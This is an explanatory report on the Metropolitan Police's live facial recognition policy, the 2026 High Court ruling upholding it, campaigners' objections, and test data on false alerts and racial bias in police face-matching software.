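The Met lays a grid of hexagons over the map of London to find its hotspots. Each hexagon has 200-metre sides, measures 400 metres between opposite corners and covers about ten hectares. The Met has kept the grid in the same position since September 2024 to track crime in each hexagon over time.

Lindsey Chiswick, the Met director responsible for facial recognition, told the court how the force scores the hexagons. Analysts count the crimes in each one over three years and the days on which they took place. They also measure the harm those crimes did, using the Cambridge Crime Harm Index, which gives serious offences more weight. They then adjust each score to account for the surrounding hexagons. Otherwise, a shopping street on a boundary might look safer than it is because the grid splits its crimes between two hexagons.

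A hexagon is a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command area. Police can also put the cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of the hotspot.

The threshold is relative, so the top quarter of hexagons qualify in a quiet part of outer London as well as in a violent part of the inner city, and they would still qualify if crime halved everywhere. Because a hexagon can qualify on either measure, hotspots could in principle cover more than a quarter of an area.

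### The argument in court

Holgate and Farbey heard the case over two days in January 2026. The claimants had narrowed their challenge a great deal. They accepted that the Met has the power to use live facial recognition and that its policy was published and understandable. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. Their barrister, Dan Squires, focused his argument about camera locations on crime hotspots. He argued that the policy left officers free to choose practically any crowded place in London.

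Squires objected in particular to the phrase "operational experience" in the definition of a hotspot. Officers can identify a hotspot from crime data, from intelligence "and/or" from "operational experience as to future criminality". Squires said that operational experience was too vague and subjective to restrain anybody. The Met replied that the phrase meant the force's collective knowledge of policing London, which the public would expect it to use. The judges agreed. They reasoned that experience alone could make a place a hotspot only if it indicated that the place was in the top quarter for crime. They saw this as very different from the hunch of an officer on the street.

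That is a fair answer to the charge that officers can act on a whim. But an outsider can check a three-year count of crimes much more easily than a judgement, drawn from experience, that crime in a particular street is about to rise into the top quarter. The judges held that the claimants were not entitled to a breakdown of the judgements behind each choice of location, and that no policy could realistically list them all.

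Squires also said that nothing prevented the Met from looking in north-east London for someone who lived and offended in the south-west. The judges thought the connection was stronger than he suggested, because many people can be on a hotspot's list only for the types of crime that are common there. But the Met's own barrister, Anya Proops, accepted that three groups need no link to the location: suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and offenders under public protection arrangements. 5 Essex Chambers' *Facial Recognition Technology Challenge Fails* (2026) therefore overstates the policy in summarising that it "required a link between the person and the area". One of the Met's barristers belongs to those chambers.

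On those three groups, the judges reasoned that if a watchlist can find some people, adding other names makes the deployment no more intrusive for innocent passers-by. That is right about scanning, since the cameras measure every face anyway, but less convincing about mistakes, because each extra name adds someone the software could confuse with a passer-by. The judgment includes laboratory results in which false alerts were roughly ten times as common with a watchlist of 10,000 as with one of 1,000.

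### The evidence the judges refused to hear

The claimants relied on Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, to show how much of London the policy opens to the cameras. He estimated that crime hotspots could cover 47 per cent of the Met's territory and their access routes another 38 per cent, or 85 per cent in all. Chiswick replied that Utley had included back gardens, business premises and the River Thames. The Met calculated that hotspots covered 25 per cent of London, and that the parts of them where a camera could stand covered 7.6 per cent. Utley then limited his analysis to roads, paths and roadsides and arrived at 62 per cent.

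The final figures are probably closer than they look. The Met's 7.6 per cent is a share of the whole of London, while Utley's 62 per cent appears to be a share of its roads and paths, which take up only a small part of the city. The share of roads and paths is more useful for someone who wants to know how likely they are to walk through a place where the police could put a camera.

Holgate and Farbey refused to admit Utley's reports. They said a policy's lawfulness depends on whether rules guide the officers' choices, not on how much of a city it covers. The claimants had not challenged the decision to use the top quarter, which determined the size of the area. Their argument was about crowded places, but their solicitors had not asked Utley to study how many people pass through the hotspots. Chiswick gave evidence that about 97 faces a minute passed the cameras at the Westfield shopping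 centre in Shepherd's Bush on one day in 2024, compared with about nine a minute at Thornton Heath on another. Both places were hotspots, while Tower Bridge and Tate Modern, which are busy, were not.

The judges also refused to admit two of Carlo's witness statements, which they regarded as mostly opinion or complaints about how the Met applied its policy. They also excluded Chiswick's last statement, and complained that she and Utley had been drawn into a back-and-forth over matters the court did not have to decide.

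### Why the claim failed

The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Unlike the South Wales documents, the Met's policy had criteria for who could be on a watchlist and where the cameras could go. The judges read these criteria together with the three use cases, as a single set of conditions that a deployment must meet. They called it "telling" that Squires had not suggested any specific safeguard that was missing.

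The judges gave considerable weight to the requirement that each deployment be proportionate. Squires had dismissed this section of the policy as merely restating the law and asking officers to follow it. The judges disagreed because it gives officers practical examples and a set order of questions. Under the Met's policy, a deployment is also less likely to be proportionate if it affects more people. This is stricter than *Bridges*, in which the Court of Appeal declined to add up small effects on many people.

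The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official equality regulator, had joined the case to argue that the technology had become more intrusive since 2020 and needed tighter rules. The judges were not persuaded that the technology, or any other relevant circumstance, had changed significantly. But the scale of its use has grown a great deal. The Commission's statistician found that the Met's watchlists averaged 15,537 people between September 2024 and May 2025, around 20 times the maximum in the South Wales case. The Met scanned 1.7 million faces over those eight months.

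### What the court left undecided

The claimants did not ask the court whether the Met's use of the cameras is proportionate, in general or at any particular deployment. *Bridges* may partly explain why, since proportionality was one of the points the claimant lost in that case. 5 Essex Chambers pointed out that the court also did not focus on whether the cameras are "necessary" under the Data Protection Act, and expected that question and discrimination to come up again.

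The claimants did not raise the equality duty. Squires suggested that the policy might lead the Met to put more cameras in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges found the point "no more than faintly asserted". They accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect could fail the legal test. Page, a legal academic at Birmingham, called this a missed opportunity in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026). Under the policy, officers "should consider" whether a deployment will particularly affect one group, but Page doubted that this would prevent a racially discriminatory choice of location.

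Some evidence also suggested that the Met had used the same watchlist in different places. Its records for 2023 and 2024 showed two lists of exactly the same size, although list sizes ranged from roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names. The judges agreed that this was hard to explain as coincidence. They drew no legal conclusion from it because the case was only about what the policy said, not what officers had done. Many of those deployments also took place before the new policy.

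The judges declined to consider networks of fixed cameras, or linking facial recognition to ordinary CCTV, because they thought that would be speculation. The Met's six-month trial of static cameras in Croydon was under way at the time of the hearing. Page argues that the policy was written mainly for mobile deployments and needs amending before the Met relies on permanent cameras. The ruling therefore offers limited reassurance about the cameras the Met plans for Soho and the West End, though a later court may find that the policy covers them.

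### How each side reads the ruling, and the appeal

Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, called the judgment "a significant and important victory for public safety", according to Twickenham Nub News' *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*. For the Met, the ruling settled the objection that had defeated South Wales Police. Panopticon, whose parent chambers supplied two of the Met's three barristers, credited careful drafting, because the Met could read *Bridges* and write its policy to avoid the same faults.

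Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, academics who study the use of AI in policing, read the judgment as raising questions that someone else should bring to court. They ask who will check whether officers follow the policy in practice, and whether officers have reasonable grounds for a stop or arrest that began with an alert. They want an independent regulator that can intervene in operations. They also think both sides did harm by treating the case as a contest to be won.

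The critics are right that the decision is narrow. It establishes that the Met's written rules are clear enough to count as law, which is necessary but not sufficient for using the cameras lawfully. It also covers only the Met's policy. Tech Policy Press' *Britain’s facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* noted that the court did not consider how other forces might use the technology. A force with vaguer rules could still lose under *Bridges*, which comes from a higher court and remains the leading authority.

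Thompson said that he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports Carlo as saying that both claimants planned to appeal. By the start of December 2026 there was no public report that they had obtained permission to appeal or that the Court of Appeal had heard the case, so the High Court's ruling stands. A new Act with its own rules on watchlists and locations could make the appeal moot, since the policy would have to change anyway.

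## Why do civil liberty groups call the cameras intrusive and indiscriminate?

The High Court's April ruling dealt with how clearly the Met had written its rules. The campaigners object mainly to the scanning itself, which would continue however clear the rules were.

### Scanning people whom nobody suspects

In its submission to the consultation, Big Brother Watch said that people should not have to identify themselves to the police unless the police suspect them of a crime. It argued that live facial recognition reverses that principle by putting innocent people through "mass identity checks". Privacy International (2026) called the "often-indiscriminate" use of such technologies mass surveillance and said it usually happens without consent.

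The system checks whether a passer-by is on the watchlist. If she isn't, the police learn only that, so "identity check" is not quite the right name for what happens to most people. The police would learn more if they searched a database of the whole population, which Big Brother Watch fears the government's planned digital ID system could create.

Cambridgeshire Police ran the cameras in Peterborough for two six-hour operations in May and June, with fewer than 600 people on each watchlist. According to McMillan (2026), in *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US*, the system scanned 56,534 faces and raised ten alerts, nine of which officers confirmed. That is more than 5,600 faces for every alert. Although police were searching for particular people, the scanning was indiscriminate in the sense that the cameras measured everyone.

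The police reply that the system deletes unmatched faces at once. In an August letter to Nottinghamshire Police, published by Open Rights Group (2026), eight campaign groups argued that the intrusion has "already occurred at the point the scan is processed". In the *Bridges* case, even a brief scan counted as an interference with privacy, but the Court of Appeal thought the effect on Ed Bridges was negligible, regardless of how many other people the cameras had scanned.

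The Court of Appeal's approach works for harms to individuals, but Big Brother Watch says the cameras also threaten privacy "as a societal norm", which people share. One shopper loses very little by walking past a camera once. If nobody can go into town without a police check, though, the town has changed, even if no single shopper could prove a loss. Whether the arrests justify that change is a value judgement that a rule on deleting data can't settle.

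The police already monitor some people without suspecting them of anything. For example, their cameras read the number plates of passing cars. Liberty is consistent on this point, as its submission asked for the new law to cover number plate tracking too. In its *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the data protection regulator (the ICO) supported responsible police use of facial recognition, provided that it is lawful, proportionate and transparent.

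### Staying away from protests and public places

The groups that wrote to Nottinghamshire Police fear that people who expect a face scan in town may be less willing to protest, vote, see a doctor or talk to a journalist. European legislators similarly warned, in a passage of the EU's AI Act that Big Brother Watch quotes, that live facial recognition may "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and indirectly discourage people from gathering.

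Big Brother Watch also cites remarks that Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, made in January 2026. She spoke of using AI to achieve what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had attempted with his Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. She said this meant that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". Big Brother Watch took this as her vision for the whole country, though the words it quotes do not make clear whether she meant everyone or only offenders.

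The evidence that the cameras keep people away is thin. The letter's main source is a 2019 report by the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body that advises on policing in the capital. The panel found that Londoners aged 16 to 24 were the age group most likely to say they would stay away from events where the Met used the cameras. At the time, the Met had run only a handful of test deployments. The groups cite this ranking but not how many young people gave that answer.

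The rest comes from individuals. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch says she has stayed away from events herself. In 2018 Baroness Jones, a Green member of the House of Lords, was challenging the Met's use of the cameras. She said whistleblowers might not be able to meet her at events where police were scanning faces, according to Leigh Day's *Legal challenge launched over "dangerously authoritarian" facial recognition cameras*. She did not say that anyone had stayed away.

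A better measurement would be hard to make because people who stay at home leave no record and crowds vary for many other reasons. Many people also don't know about a deployment in time to change their plans. Liberty says the advance notice is in practice a social media post on the morning of the deployment. Any deterrent effect would therefore come mostly from a general sense that cameras might be there, as in Bentham's prison. This plausibly puts some people off, but nobody knows how many.

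Police use of the cameras at protests is better documented than the cameras' effect on turnout. South Wales Police scanned Bridges at an anti-arms protest, and Big Brother Watch also lists the 2023 British Grand Prix at Silverstone as an example. Liberty cites the European Court of Human Rights, which said in *Glukhin v Russia* that live facial recognition needs "the highest level of justification". The Russian authorities had prosecuted Glukhin after he staged a peaceful solo protest on the Moscow metro.

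Under the Met's policy, officers should take particular care near some of the places the groups worry about, such as clinics and polling stations, but they can still put cameras there.

### Having to prove who you are

When the system flags the wrong person, that person has to convince officers of the mistake. Shaun Thompson had to do this near London Bridge, even though the officers doubted the match. The letter to Nottinghamshire Police describes another case, in Romford, east London, where Met officers stopped a 14-year-old boy after the system misidentified him. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, academics who independently examined the Met's use of the cameras, described him as "visibly distressed and clearly intimidated".

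In a June statement on the Met's static cameras, Big Brother Watch (2026) compared walking past them to entering "a digital police line-up". The comparison is fair in that both include innocent people alongside suspects, but the innocent people in a real line-up have volunteered.

The usual reply is that a human being makes the final decision, as Neil Basu, the former counter-terrorism chief, argued when he backed the government's plans. An officer who sees that the two pictures don't match can prevent a wrongful arrest, and sometimes a needless stop as well. But when the officer is unsure, the obvious way to find out is to stop the person and ask. The case of the boy in Romford shows that Nottinghamshire Police oversimplified when they told the public that anyone who wasn't coming to the area to commit crime had "nothing to worry about".

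The records behind a watchlist can also be wrong. Home Office documents describe live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, which concerns people's immigration status, not crimes. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in the UK, warned that erroneous records could wrongly flag people (The Dispute Index, *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object*, 2026). A more accurate algorithm would not prevent this, because the software could match the face correctly and still send officers to someone who had done nothing wrong.

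### Children and vulnerable people on watchlists

Campaigners say watchlists include people the police have no reason to arrest. The policies of the Met and Avon and Somerset Police allow this for some people at risk. According to McMillan, Cambridgeshire Police describes its lists more narrowly, as including people wanted for offences or on warrants, and high-risk offenders under court-imposed requirements.

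Big Brother Watch also says that police have targeted people with mental health problems, citing a press report on the 2017 Remembrance Sunday service at the Cenotaph.

The police case for such entries is that officers can protect a vulnerable person only if they find them. Liberty partly agrees. Its petition *I oppose facial recognition* says that if the police keep the cameras, the law should let them search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, none of whom is wanted for a crime. Liberty's objection therefore depends partly on why the police are looking for someone, as well as on whether that person is innocent. The two sides disagree most about children suspected of minor offences.

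### The letter to Nottinghamshire Police

Nottinghamshire's police force announced in July 2026 that it would use the cameras from a marked van. It was not among the 14 forces on Statewatch's June list of users. Its watchlist would consist of people suspected of serious crimes, which could include robbery, burglary and sexual offences, according to Nottinghamshire PCC's *Police deploy facial recognition technology to help identify criminals* (2026).

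The eight groups wrote to the force on 19 August and asked it to halt its plans at least until Parliament had legislated. They rejected the force's description of facial recognition as "just another tool to fight crime", and said that the cameras treat everyone as "a suspect by default". The signatories were Big Brother Watch, Liberty, Open Rights Group, Statewatch, Defend Digital Me, Race Equality First, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (an American digital rights group) and StopWatch, which campaigns on stop and search.

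Their most specific concern was Operation View, the force's campaign against anti-social behaviour by young people. The radio station LBC had reported that the force already held "a watchlist of young people believed to be causing the most problems", some of them only 11. The groups argued that using the cameras to find these children would be highly disproportionate. Police reportedly know many of them already, so officers could probably find them in less intrusive ways. If that is right, it would be hard to show that the plan meets the legal test of necessity.

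They also suggested that the cameras could make the children behave worse and turn them against the police from a young age, but their only example was the stop in Romford. They said the force did not appear to have consulted any children's rights groups, a claim that is easier to check.

The force may not have meant to load these children's pictures into the system. The announcement referred to serious crimes, and the list that LBC described may have been an ordinary police list of known troublemakers. The groups wrote only that the force "could" use the cameras this way. Nottinghamshire Police does not appear to have answered the letter publicly.

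### Cameras first, law later

StopWatch told the Home Office that law enforcement agencies had repeatedly "introduced biometric surveillance first and sought legal justification later". Big Brother Watch contrasts such surveillance with DNA and fingerprints, which have specific legislation.

Parliament has had repeated warnings. The Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended an immediate moratorium in 2019. Two years later, thirty groups complained that the police and the Home Office had "completely bypassed" Parliament, according to Computer Weekly's *Campaign groups claim police have bypassed Parliament with plans for live facial-recognition*. In January 2024, the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee called for a legislative framework. Four local councils, three of them in London, have also passed symbolic motions calling for bans.

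Ministers were slow to engage with the argument. In August 2025 a critic told BBC radio that police had developed the technology "pretty much completely outside the law". Diana Johnson, then the policing minister, replied that the point was to give officers the tools to keep people safe, according to Newswav's *Cooper defends live facial recognition expansion amid privacy row*. Her reply defended using the cameras but didn't explain why Parliament had no say. By December the Home Office was acknowledging "legitimate concerns" about the technology.

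When the consultation opened that month, Big Brother Watch said that police had used the cameras for a decade without "a democratic or legal basis". The Met uses them under the common law, and after the April ruling it is hard to argue that this use has no legal basis. But Parliament has never voted on when the police may use the cameras, so the complaint about a democratic basis still stands.

On 26 January 2026, while the consultation was still open, the government announced 40 more camera vans. Liberty (2026) accused it of "undermining its own consultation". Big Brother Watch (2026) ranked the expansion among the gravest threats British policing has ever posed to civil liberties. Liberty also complained that the consultation never asked whether the police should use these technologies at all.

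### A ban, or a ban with exceptions

Campaigners often call for a ban, but most of their detailed proposals would allow some use of live facial recognition. In 2020 Liberty argued that police could not use facial recognition without threatening people's rights. In its current petition, Liberty still calls for a ban on police use of the live cameras, but then sets out the minimum conditions under which it would tolerate them. In its submission to the consultation, Liberty supported a ban "as a baseline", with exceptions for serious need and independent authorisation.

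Big Brother Watch comes closer to calling for an outright ban. It told the Home Office that indiscriminate mass surveillance "can never be a proportionate interference with human rights" and that the law should explicitly prohibit live facial recognition. But it also said the law should be at least as strict as the EU's rules, which allow live use in a few serious and urgent situations. Statewatch wants facial recognition "prohibited in most cases" and allowed only in very specific circumstances.

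In June 2026 these three groups and eight others called for a ban on live use, with strictly defined exceptions, in a joint statement published by Big Brother Watch (2026). They wanted the safeguards in the Act itself rather than in "easily-amendable codes of practice or guidance". The other signatories included the research body the Ada Lovelace Institute and the legal reform group JUSTICE. The End Violence Against Women Coalition and Rights of Women also signed, although the Home Office promotes the technology as part of its mission to halve violence against women and girls.

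### The campaigners and the November promise

The government's plan would permit police use of facial recognition under conditions, many of them in a code of practice, whereas the groups' joint statement calls for a ban on live use, with exceptions. In its formal response, the Home Office recognised "differing views on how a future framework should be constituted" but did not adopt the groups' approach.

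Neither Big Brother Watch nor Liberty appears to have published a full response to the November promise on its website. In comments to the press, Big Brother Watch was hostile to the cameras and said little about the proposed law. The phrase "alarming escalation", which TechRadar put in its headline that day, comes from the group's June statement about static cameras. On 20 November Big Brother Watch attacked the Met's phone app trial as intrusive scanning without consent, so the promise had not softened its opposition to new deployments.

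### What a better law could change

Parliament could meet several of these objections. It could keep children suspected of minor offences off watchlists, require proper notice, and keep the cameras away from demonstrations. Passing an Act would also give the police the democratic authority that campaigners say they lack, though only after a decade of using the cameras. The law could limit what officers may demand from someone after an alert and give people a remedy for mistakes, but it can't guarantee that the system will never flag the wrong person.

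No law that allows the cameras can remove the objection to scanning people without suspicion. Even if the police used one camera for an hour to find a kidnapped child, it would scan the face of everyone who walked past. People who think this is wrong in itself will oppose even the narrowest law, but those who consider it a minor harm will want to know what the police gain from it.

The cameras' effect on protest and public life depends partly on whether people trust the police. Passers-by cannot tell whether a camera van is searching for one kidnapper or 15,000 people, so strict limits would reassure them only if they knew about the limits and believed the police followed them.

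## How often do the cameras pick out the wrong person, and who bears the errors?

Live facial recognition now very rarely picks out the wrong person. In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned more than three million faces and counted ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Eight of the ten people were Black. Tests also show that the software's false matches mostly involve Black and Asian people and become rare for everyone only if the police set the match threshold high enough.

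### False alerts and missed matches

The system can raise a false alert, or it can fail to recognise someone on the watchlist, which is a missed match. Engineers measure false alerts by the false positive identification rate, the share of people not on the watchlist who trigger an alert. They measure missed matches by counting how many people on the watchlist the system recognises as they walk past.

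Police find out about most false alerts because officers compare the two pictures or speak to the person, but they rarely find out about missed matches because the system raises no alert when it fails to recognise a wanted person. Researchers have to count missed matches by putting volunteers on a watchlist and sending them past the cameras.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested facial recognition for the Met and South Wales Police in the summer of 2022. Mansfield (2023) reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. The 405 volunteers, aged 12 to 76, were mostly extras from acting agencies, along with some police cadets. They walked past the cameras about 4,000 times at five real deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. The laboratory later ran the video through NEC's NeoFace, the software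 both forces used. It did this with the volunteers' pictures on a watchlist, to see how often the software recognised them, and again without those pictures, so that any alert for a volunteer had to be false.

The watchlist also held about 178,000 custody images, roughly 20 times as many as any list the police had used, because a normal list would have produced too few errors to study. Mansfield then scaled the results down to a list of 10,000, assuming that the number of false alerts is proportional to the length of the list.

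| Match threshold | Volunteers on the watchlist recognised | False alerts, scaled to a watchlist of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | about 1 in 1,500 people |
| 0.58 | 88% | about 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.60 | 85% | about 1 in 7,000 |
| 0.62 | 82% | fewer than 1 in 25,000 |
| 0.64 | 79% | none in the test |

Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 removed every false alert, but the software then missed 21 per cent of the volunteers instead of 6 per cent.

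With its default threshold of 0.6 and slightly looser rules about which faces to process, the software recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers and raised a false alert for about one person in 6,000. An older version, using much shorter watchlists, recognised 72 per cent and raised a false alert for one person in 1,000.

The 89 per cent figure is probably higher than the software would achieve in ordinary use. The laboratory used good, recent photographs of the volunteers and asked them not to look down at their phones, whereas police may have to match years-old custody pictures to pedestrians who are looking at theirs. On the busiest day in Oxford Street, the software recognised 91 per cent of volunteers taller than 170 centimetres but only 77 per cent of shorter ones, probably because the crowd blocked the camera's view of them.

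### One false alert, two percentages

The police and their critics often quote very different error rates for the same cameras, and both can be right. In Cambridgeshire Police's two operations in Peterborough, for example, the system scanned 56,534 faces and officers confirmed nine of the ten alerts. The one unconfirmed alert was 10% of all alerts but less than 0.002% of faces scanned.

To estimate how many false alerts to expect, multiply the number of faces by the false positive identification rate. For a watchlist of 1,000 images, Mansfield put NeoFace's rate at about one in 60,000:

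56,534 × 1/60,000 ≈ 0.9

So the police could have expected about one false alert, and they got one if the unconfirmed alert was wrong. The close agreement is partly luck, since the Peterborough watchlists listed fewer than 600 people and the vans may have used different software.

That one error is 0.002 per cent of the faces scanned but 10 per cent of the alerts. The share of faces matters to someone deciding whether to worry about walking past a van, while the share of alerts matters more to an officer deciding how far to trust the system and to the person the officer is about to stop.

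The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many people on the watchlist happen to walk past. If nobody on the list had gone into Peterborough on those days, the same single error would have made up 100 per cent of the alerts. This makes changes over time hard to interpret. South West Londoner reported, from the Met's deployment records, that false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of the force's alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. The software had improved, but 87.5 per cent is exactly seven in eight, so the 2020 figure may come from a handful of alerts.

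The British Transport Police's trial produced one false match in more than 500,000 faces, according to Liang. That is a very low error rate per face, but without the total number of alerts, it doesn't show what share of alerts were correct.

### What the Met's ten false alerts can show

The Metropolitan Police reported a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), or ten people wrongly flagged from more than three million faces. Officers did not stop four of the ten, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. Shaun Thompson's much longer stop took place before the period these figures cover. In a later statement, the force counted 12 false alerts for "last year", again from more than three million faces.

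Ten false alerts is far fewer than expected from the 2023 test. At one false alert per 6,000 people, three million faces would produce about 500. This is most likely because the Met uses a higher threshold than 0.6. The count also depends on officers noticing each mistake. If they let someone walk on without checking, they may never know whether the alert was right.

Big Brother Watch called it "disturbing" that 80 per cent of the people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met replied that the figure came from "a very small sample size" and that the imbalance was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily explain it.

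A small sample can still reveal a large imbalance. Suppose half the people who walked past the cameras were Black, a far higher share than in London as a whole. If the errors fell on passers-by at random, the chance that eight or more of the ten were Black would be about 5 per cent. If 40 per cent of the passers-by were Black, it would be about 1 per cent. Chance is therefore a poor explanation unless the crowds were very unusual. The Met may have compared the ten with something other than the crowd, such as the people on its watchlists.

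Ten cases are too few to show how large the imbalance is. If nothing else changed, the long-run share of false alerts involving Black people could plausibly be anywhere between 44 and 97 per cent. The cases also cannot show whether the imbalance is caused by the software, the choice of locations or the make-up of the watchlists.

### Which faces the live software confuses

The volunteers in the 2023 test give better evidence about the software itself, because the laboratory knew who had walked past. At a threshold of 0.6, seven of them triggered false alerts: four Asian, three Black and no White volunteers, although White volunteers had made 45 per cent of the walks. Mansfield judged that this imbalance was not statistically significant. At 0.56, the software wrongly flagged 22 Black, eight Asian and three White volunteers, and that imbalance was statistically significant.

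Mansfield concluded that the system was "equitable" at thresholds of 0.6 and above, and recommended that police keep to those thresholds where they could. That is sound advice, but a difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. He also used searches with still photographs to estimate the error rates for a watchlist resembling the Met's. At 0.6, the estimates were about one in 4,300 for Black men, one in 4,600 for Asian men and one in 4,700 for Black women. For White men and women, they were below one in 10,000.

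The test also found differences in missed matches. The software recognised Black women on 83 per cent of their walks, compared with about 90 per cent for everyone else. The probability of a gap that large arising by chance was 0.051, just above the conventional 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. The recognition rate for volunteers under 21 was 84 per cent, significantly lower than for older people, but most of the under-21s had walked past on the most crowded day.

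Big Brother Watch (2023) took the study to confirm that the technology has race and sex biases, which police can only mitigate through their settings. The Met has used the same study to defend its cameras. In August 2025 an expert rejected the force's claim that the study supported bias-free use, according to a headline collected in *Metropolitan Police's Use of Live Facial Recognition Sparks Bias and Rights Concerns* (2025). The critics are right that the software misidentifies people from some groups more often than others. The Met's best answer is that a high threshold makes errors so rare that they affect few people in any group, but the remaining errors can still be spread very unequally between groups.

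### Corsight's software and the pause in Essex

Other forces use other suppliers, and thresholds can't be compared between suppliers because each has its own scale. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested Corsight's software on the 2022 videos, with 401 of the volunteers and a watchlist of 180,000 images.

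At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, Corsight's software did about as well as NEC's. It recognised 89 per cent of the volunteers, and the laboratory estimated one false alert per 5,700 people for a watchlist of 18,000. Only three volunteers, two Black and one Asian, triggered false alerts, too few to reveal a difference between groups. The laboratory considered the software equitable at that setting.

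At a threshold of 50, the software was not equitable with a watchlist of 18,000. The average false alert rate was one in 1,900, within the College of Policing's guideline of fewer than one per 1,000 people, but the estimated rate for Black women was about one in 375. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate for Black women fell to about one in 3,700, and the laboratory considered the software equitable. Police could therefore make a fair system unfair by lowering the threshold a little or using a longer watchlist. The Met's watchlists averaged more than 15,000 people in 2024 and 2025, so 18,000 is a realistic size.

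These estimates are rough because only ten volunteers triggered any false alerts at a threshold of 50. The police left the result out of their public summary. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* says that the laboratory considered thresholds of 63, 55 and 50, but gives fairness findings only for 63 and 55.

Essex Police suspended its cameras because they were more likely to recognise some groups than others. University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 volunteers past the cameras during a real deployment, and the system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Particle.news' *Essex Police Pause Live Facial Recognition After Bias Findings* reports that the system was more likely to recognise Black volunteers than those of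 other ethnic groups, and men than women, but that false alerts were extremely rare.

Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the ICO made the pause public. The system was more likely to correctly recognise Black people on the watchlist than other people on it. They wrote that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people, which could give the false impression that the system was flagging innocent people. The difference can still be unfair when every alert is correct. If a watchlist has 100 Black people and 100 White people, and the system recognises 60 of the Black people but only 40 of the White people, the police will stop more Black people.

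Corsight probably supplied the software in Essex too, because Essex Police (2026) listed in its equality assessment an American government test of Corsight's algorithm that the supplier had provided during procurement. The NPL's results for Corsight tend in the same direction as those of the Cambridge study. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised 94 per cent of Black men and 86 per cent of White men. That difference was not statistically significant, and it arose partly because more Black volunteers came on the day when recognition was best.

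Essex Police said that two academic reviews it had commissioned reached different conclusions about bias. It revised its policies, updated the software and believed it had fixed the problem. By 20 March 2026 it was ready to resume facial recognition, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026). The ICO said that "all forces should conduct routine testing for bias", quoted in Gadget Review's *Essex Police Pauses Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias Concerns*.

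### The police database's larger bias

The clearest evidence of racial bias concerns retrospective searches of the Police National Database, which use software from Cognitec. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory searched for photographs of the same volunteers among about 180,000 custody images. When a volunteer was in the database and the software simply ranked the most similar faces, it put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

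But ranking always produces a name, even when the right person isn't in the database. A threshold prevents that by removing weak matches, and at a threshold of 0.9 the software returned no wrong candidates at all. At 0.8, it returned at least one in 2.7 per cent of the searches for people who weren't in the database. The groups fared very differently:

| Group | In the database and found (threshold 0.9) | Not in the database, but wrong candidate returned (threshold 0.8) |
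|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% |

The rate of wrong candidates also differed by age. At 0.8, it was 5.2 per cent for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1 per cent for those over 41.

A false alert from a live camera harms the passer-by it flags. In a retrospective search, the person harmed is someone whose custody photograph resembles the suspect and who may be investigated as a result. That person is usually, though not always, from the same demographic group as the person in the searched picture.

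The test rates do not apply directly to real searches. The actual database holds about 19 million searchable images, over 100 times as many as the test, so a search has more chances of producing a wrong match. CCTV stills are also often much worse than the volunteers' photographs.

The police knew that a higher match threshold would reduce the bias. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered one, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer "investigative leads". Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced potential matches had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

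That is a much bigger loss than the laboratory's results would suggest. With the volunteers' good photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced the share of correct matches only from 99 to 92 per cent. Real CCTV stills may score lower even when they show the right person, in which case the police lost many useful leads. Or many of the lost leads may have pointed to the wrong person. To find out, the police would need to check how many of the lost matches were correct.

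The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Liberty Investigates which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test states that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate at a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. The Home Office nevertheless said the bias arose "in a limited set of circumstances".

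The Home Office pointed out that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match, and that police reissued their training and guidance after the test. It also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the software. The ICO demanded "urgent clarity" about the findings, according to Quinn in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. The software's age may have been part of the problem. *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, from Biometric Update, reports that the database used version 5.5 when Cognitec had already reached 5.9, and that the company said its later upgrades had significantly reduced bias.

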